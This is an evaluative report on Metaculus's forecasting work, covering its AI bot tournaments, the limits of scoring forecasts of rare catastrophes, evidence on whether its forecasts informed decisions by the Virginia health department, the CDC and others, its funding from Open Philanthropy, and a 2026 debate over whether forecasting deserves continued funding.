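FutureEval is direct evidence that Metaculus is working on its charter commitment to forecasters and forecasting researchers. Metaculus published its methods and results, shared the code and prompts of its own bots, and invited researchers to request data. It also surveys developers and publishes their advice. In spring, seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists, so the programme has reached people outside the large AI companies.

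Publication can be slow. The spring tournament ended in April, and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the results in September. Outside access to the data is important because Metaculus writes the questions, selects the Pros and analyses the scores.

### From short-term questions to rare catastrophes

The bot tournaments provide little evidence about accuracy on the extreme risks Open Philanthropy had in mind in 2022, because their questions resolve within months and a large share resolve as Yes (33% of the yes-or-no questions in spring).

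Scores distinguish poorly between good and bad forecasts of rare events. Suppose 99 unrelated disasters each have a 1% chance of happening this year. A careful forecaster gives each of them 1%, and a complacent one gives each of them 0.1%, a tenth of the true risk. There is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and then the complacent forecaster wins by 0.9 points per question. If one disaster does happen, the complacent forecaster loses by only 1.4 points per question, about the size of the gap that Metaculus couldn't distinguish from luck in spring. Forecasters can't enter the right probability for anything rarer than one in a thousand, because Metaculus's lower limit is 0.1%.

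Past events are also a weaker guide to unprecedented dangers than to car deliveries or petrol prices. Progress in AI may be especially hard to forecast. Alexander wrote that top forecasters, both human and AI, had underestimated it every year. Prieto found similar underestimates on the benchmark questions in the earlier Metaculus tournament. Alexander cited a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single low forecast doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, but repeated errors in the same direction are a reason for doubt.

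Planning against a catastrophe also requires conditional forecasts, such as how much a particular safety rule would reduce the risk. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

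## Whether the forecasts informed decisions, 2022 to 2026

Metaculus's charter commits it to informing the decisions of people who serve the public good. Evidence that it has done so has four levels of strength:

- Published: Metaculus put out a forecast that decision makers could have read.
- Commissioned: an institution asked for the forecast or helped to design it.
- Used: an official at the institution says that staff used it.
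- Decisive: the institution made a different decision because of it.

The last level is hard to reach because it requires knowing what the institution would have done without the forecasts. On the known evidence, none of these six projects reaches it.

| Forecasts | Outside partner | Highest level supported |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and public health, 2021–23 | Virginia Department of Health | Used |
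| Nuclear risk during the war in Ukraine, 2022 | None named | Published |
| AI in US and Chinese nuclear command, 2022 | Institute for Security and Technology | Commissioned |
| Chinese AI chips | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Commissioned |
| Respiratory disease, 2024–25 | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Commissioned; used, according to Metaculus |
| Work with a charity evaluator, 2024–25 | GiveWell | Commissioned |

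### COVID-19 in Virginia

The strongest case is Keep Virginia Safe, a tournament that Metaculus and Virginia's health department opened in April 2021, 17 months before Metaculus announced its charter. The University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute provided research support. The department's COVID-19 teams listed what they were most unsure about, Metaculus turned this into dozens of possible questions, and officials ranked and edited them. In all, 224 people made 14,937 forecasts on 86 questions.

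The best evidence of use is a modest but specific example from the Virginia Department of Health itself. Its *Modeling and Foresight during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) records that Metaculus forecasts helped staff anticipate how many virus samples the CDC would require for genetic sequencing in spring 2021. The university's models later replaced the forecasts for this purpose.

The same document contains a good example of decisive evidence, though it did not involve Metaculus. The decision, the alternative and the result are all known. Early in the pandemic, other states were setting up field hospitals, often at great expense. Virginia paused its own plans because of the university's projections and advice from RAND, a research organisation. Most of the field hospitals built elsewhere stood empty, and the department says the pause saved a substantial amount of money.

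Metaculus came closest to this in its own evaluation of the tournament, written by Nikos Bosse. As the Omicron wave approached in late 2021, the department knew how many hospital beds it had but little about whether there would be enough staff. Metaculus forecast the average pay of travel nurses, who fill temporary posts at short-staffed hospitals. Bosse wrote that these forecasts contributed to "key decisions on hospital and workforce flexibility", but did not say which decisions or how they might have differed without the forecasts. Metaculus forecasts also reached the governor at least once.

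Bosse acknowledged that few of the questions "were linked directly to policy decisions". This is credible because Metaculus had an incentive to present the project favourably. Accuracy doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since the final median forecast was within 10% of the outcome on 19 of 30 questions about quantities. Communicating the forecasts was harder. Staff used forecasts of the month in which cases would peak to calculate the chance that the peak had passed. This went wrong when forecasts were out of date, because they still spread probability across several past months, only one of which could have been the peak.

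The partnership continued after the charter, and Metaculus opened a second tournament in January 2023. In the announcement, Metaculus (2023) quoted Robert Mauskapf, the department's director of emergency preparedness, as saying that its work "helps us respond proactively to emerging public health threats". That March, Metaculus relayed examples from the department, including a forecast that a second flu peak was unlikely, which was supposed to help officials put their resources elsewhere.

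The Virginia Department of Health's *Situation Update* (2023), issued in September as Tropical Storm Ophelia approached, still included two of the forecasts among its key figures. One gave a 4% chance that the World Health Organization would identify a new COVID-19 variant of concern that year. The other estimated that some part of Virginia would have coastal flooding, high winds or tropical storms on 11 days in 2023. The department labelled the outside information "for situational awareness only", so the briefing shows that staff saw the forecasts but not that they acted on them.

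Metaculus's *Keep Virginia Safe II* (2023) carries a notice dated eight days later, 30 September, that officials had finished using the data, although the tournament continued. The Virginia Department of Health's *Foresight & Analytics* page, updated in June 2024, lists no later tournament. Metaculus's best-documented government partnership therefore lasted about two and a half years, including only one year after the charter.

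### Nuclear risk

Metaculus's nuclear forecasts were more relevant to the catastrophic risks that concerned Open Philanthropy, but there is less evidence that anyone used them. Its *Red Lines in Ukraine* (2022) opened four days after Russia's invasion, with questions that Peter Scoblic had designed to give early warning of Russian nuclear use. In March, Metaculus recruited 13 Pro Forecasters for a private project and published the results.

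Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports that the Pros' median estimate of the chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia beginning in 2022 was 0.35%. The definition required each side to launch at least 100 warheads. The Pros also gave a 35% chance that Russia would place nuclear weapons in Belarus by the end of the year. Metaculus presented the project as its own response to the war and named no client, so the evidence shows only that the forecasts were published. Both projects predate the $5.5 million grant.

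Only the question about full-scale war allowed forecasts below 1%. Many of the Pros thought other events, such as a nuclear detonation in Ukraine, had a less than 1% chance of happening, so Metaculus could report only "≤1%" for them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) explains that, in theory, an estimate of the overall risk should help policymakers decide how much money, time and political capital to spend on reducing it. An upper limit of 1% is not much help with that, because a risk of one in 100 and a risk of one in 10,000 would justify very different budgets.

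The Institute for Security and Technology was involved in its forecasts from the start. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes how the institute imagined worst-case scenarios, worked back to the trends that could produce them, and then wrote questions about those trends with Metaculus. Three of the paper's five authors were from Metaculus, including Lawrence Phillips, the head of its new AI team. The institute's *IST to Partner with Metaculus on Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022) calls the project a partnership, so the forecasts were "commissioned" only in the broad sense that an outside institution wanted them and helped to shape them.

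The Pros estimated a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028, and a 15% chance that China would. These figures are easy to misread. They give the chance that a country does this by 2028 *and* that credible public reporting reveals it by 2038. One forecaster's working shows the difference:

- United States: 60% chance of adoption × 35% chance of disclosure = 21%
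- China: 70% chance of adoption × 15% chance of disclosure = 10.5%

This forecaster thought China was more likely to adopt the technology but gave it half the overall probability. The Pros generally agreed that China was more likely to adopt it, though their published figure for China was lower. A diplomat who saw only the two percentages would therefore think they expected the opposite. The 8% chance of a Chinese nuclear test by 2028 is similarly misleading, because the forecasters generally thought the true probability was higher but that a test might remain secret.

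The partnership was supposed to help identify diplomatic measures that could prevent unwanted escalation. The 2022 forecasts covered the dangers but not the measures, and the partners planned to produce recommendations later. No government official is known to have commented on using the forecasts.

### AI chips, respiratory disease and charity

The tournament on Chinese AI chips was more directly about AI policy. Metaculus ran it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, so it counts as commissioned. It would rank higher only if the institute, or an official it advised, stated how they used the forecasts.

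The work with the CDC may belong a level higher. In a review of its recent activities, Metaculus (2025) reported that the agency had for the first time included combined probability estimates in its respiratory disease outlook, for the 2024–25 season. Eight Pro Forecasters were also sending the CDC regular forecasts and analysis. If the agency published the probabilities, it used them at least to inform the public. But this account comes from Metaculus, which supplied the forecasts, and it doesn't connect them to any decision about vaccines, staff or money.

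Metaculus describes its work with GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, only as a collaboration. It gave a more specific result for its forecasting contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, saying that the contest led to several job offers for top performers. Those hiring decisions depended on Metaculus, but they concerned the forecasters' skill rather than the events being forecast.

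### Annual reports on the charter

Two of Metaculus's reviews could count as the annual reports it promised on the charter.

Dempsey's letter for 2022 covers the calendar year Metaculus adopted the charter. Dempsey mentions the three public benefits but doesn't assess each in turn, though much of the letter is relevant to them. Metaculus launched 13 tournaments, published 40 essays and supplied forecasts for more than 800 news articles. Dempsey lists partners and describes some forecasts as policy-relevant, but doesn't identify a decision that the forecasts affected.

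The February 2025 review describes new features, contests, partnerships and press coverage since mid-2024. Metaculus wrote it mainly for regular users of the site. It serves as a progress report but isn't organised around the charter.

The two reviews do not cover 2023, the first half of 2024 or anything after early February 2025. It is unclear whether Metaculus reported on the charter for those periods. A shorter notice from Metaculus covers January 2023 to August 2025, but it is about the $21,966 in prize money that forecasters had donated to charity. The two reviews therefore do not show that Metaculus kept its promise of annual reports, and neither measures Metaculus's performance on each commitment.

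### $11.25 million for the platform

Open Philanthropy continued to fund the platform, recommending $3 million in April 2023 and $2.75 million in 2024. With the $5.5 million from 2022, the three platform grants total $11.25 million. That total excludes the $532,400 for comparing AI with human forecasters, which is described in Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*.

The later grants put more emphasis on decisions. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had hoped for better planning tools. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* adds that more accurate forecasts would enable people working on AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness to make better decisions. Open Philanthropy gave the same reason in 2024 and praised Metaculus's forecasting record. Neither description gives an example of a decision that the earlier funding had improved, though Open Philanthropy may have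 had evidence it did not publish.

It is unclear whether Metaculus has received a newer platform grant. The funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, had planned to spend $8–10 million on a round of projects using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. On 25 February 2026, it announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of those projects. The fund has been inactive since 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, including one for work on transformative AI, so the closure does not rule out more money for Metaculus. Coefficient Giving did not give a reason for the closure in either notice.

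### Probabilities or reasons

In *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, Dan Schwarz offered one explanation for why accurate forecasts might go unused. Schwarz argued that the facts, reasons and models behind a forecast are often more useful than the probability. Someone who disagrees with a model can change one of its assumptions and see how the forecast changes, which they can't do if they have only the probability.

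Schwarz blamed the incentives in forecasting tournaments. Organisers need at least about 30 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and few people can spend ten hours on each, so the best strategy is to get roughly the right answer to everything and move on. Even in a Forecasting Research Institute study centred on whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, participants averaged 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half each. Schwarz once spent half a day on a single Supreme Court case that had looked easy, and the forecast kept improving as the models did.

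The nuclear command forecasts support this argument, because the percentages for the United States and China are misleading without the reasoning behind them. Virginia's experience is more mixed, since the health department wrote that its modelling team sometimes gave academic answers full of qualifications when staff "just need a number". People choosing between policies need to know what an estimate depends on, but the estimate alone may be enough for ordering supplies.

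Writing good explanations also takes time that forecasters could spend on more questions. And decision makers may ask for reasons because they don't trust the forecasts, in which case a longer record of accuracy might help more. In Schwarz's experience, though, senior people would accept a chart of past accuracy and still ask what they were supposed to do with the forecast.

Schwarz had a commercial interest in the argument, since FutureSearch sells forecasts with the research attached. The company later received $356,000 from Open Philanthropy to automate the writing of forecasting questions, according to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*. But the funder came to share part of his view. Coefficient Giving wrote in its request for proposals that a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision makers, and referred readers to FutureSearch on this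 point.

### Metaculus's plan to make forecasts useful

Metaculus largely accepted the criticism. In its 2024 product plan, Sylvain Chevalier wrote that forecasting should lead to smarter decisions but that "no one knows the best way to do it". Deger Turan, the chief executive, contributed to the plan and had commented on a draft of Schwarz's essay.

Chevalier thought forecasts had to be trustworthy, understandable and relevant. Newcomers to the site did not know what to do with a 75% forecast, and even a definite answer to some questions wouldn't have changed anyone's mind. Chevalier proposed that forecasters and decision makers write questions together, and that Metaculus collect forecasters' arguments and base rates (how often similar things have happened before) in a structured form. The site would also have a separate view for readers who wanted explanations more than a place to forecast.

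The most ambitious proposals were for conditional forecasts. One of Chevalier's examples was the size of the British economy in 2030 if the country voted to leave the European Union. Such forecasts appeal to decision makers but can easily mislead. If governors impose mask rules only when an epidemic is getting worse, forecasters would correctly expect more deaths with a mask rule than without one, even if masks save lives, because the rule is a sign of a bad epidemic.

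Chevalier suggested avoiding the problem by asking directly how much difference a policy would make. Nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened under the other policy, so Metaculus couldn't settle such a question or score the answers. It would then lack its main evidence of quality on the questions that matter most to policymakers.

Metaculus had tried some of these ideas by February 2025. One project made conditional forecasts of the consequences of the 2024 US presidential election, and the chance of Russian gains in Ukraine differed greatly depending on the winner. Another combined several forecasts into an index of how ready the world would be for artificial general intelligence. Both address the weaknesses Chevalier described, but the review does not name anyone who used them to make a decision.

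### The 2026 dispute over funding

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market site, called on the effective altruism movement to stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on it, including millions of dollars a year for Metaculus, and argued that this much money should have produced visible results. By the critic's account, donors could point to cage-free hens or lives saved from malaria, but to few decisions that forecasts had clearly improved.

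The critic accepted that the early grants might have been reasonable bets with a small chance of a large payoff, but funding on that basis means stopping when the payoff doesn't arrive. They also thought that people overestimate forecasting's importance because they enjoy it, and that supporters had started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on. The critic had done well at forecasting, so they had some personal interest in people thinking it useful. Another experienced forecaster had earlier made a similar complaint about Metaculus in particular, guessing that its AI tournament had improved almost no important decisions.

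The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the influence was confidential, and said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on developing more powerful models and advised senior US national security officials. One public example was a Coefficient Giving call for better AI benchmarks, which forecasts from an institute tournament had helped inspire. The funder cited the tournament when it announced the call. The chief executive also argued that forecasting should be judged like the work of think tanks, whose effects are spread out and hard to measure.

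The reply was mainly a defence of the institute, as the chief executive acknowledged, and parts of it count against Metaculus. According to the reply, ordinary forecasting platforms don't attract the experts policymakers rely on and are hard to cite in government reports. The reply presented the institute's surveys of experts as a way to fill that gap. Metaculus is not known to have replied.

The critic pointed out that the chief executive's job depends on this kind of work. The institute also shares a funder with Metaculus. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records two Open Philanthropy grants to the institute worth about $6.3 million. In a study of nuclear risk published by Open Nuclear Network (2024), the institute's researchers wrote that the work would not have been possible without Open Philanthropy's support. Confidential successes may be real,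 but outsiders can't check them, and the funders who have seen the details are judging their own past grants.

Forecasts that influence decisions don't always improve them. One reader objected that top forecasters had put the chance of human extinction from AI at only about 1%, and that companies relying on such estimates might have adopted weaker safeguards. Anyone who thinks the risk is much higher would count that as harm. A full evaluation would have to cover whether the forecasts improved decisions as well as whether they changed them.

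The reply's argument about indirect influence applies more readily to Metaculus. Predictions of when powerful AI will arrive affect what people study, where they work and which projects they fund, and Metaculus's question on general AI is one of the best-known sources of them. The question may have influenced many individual choices that no institution recorded, although its strict criteria make the forecast date a poor guide for some of those choices.
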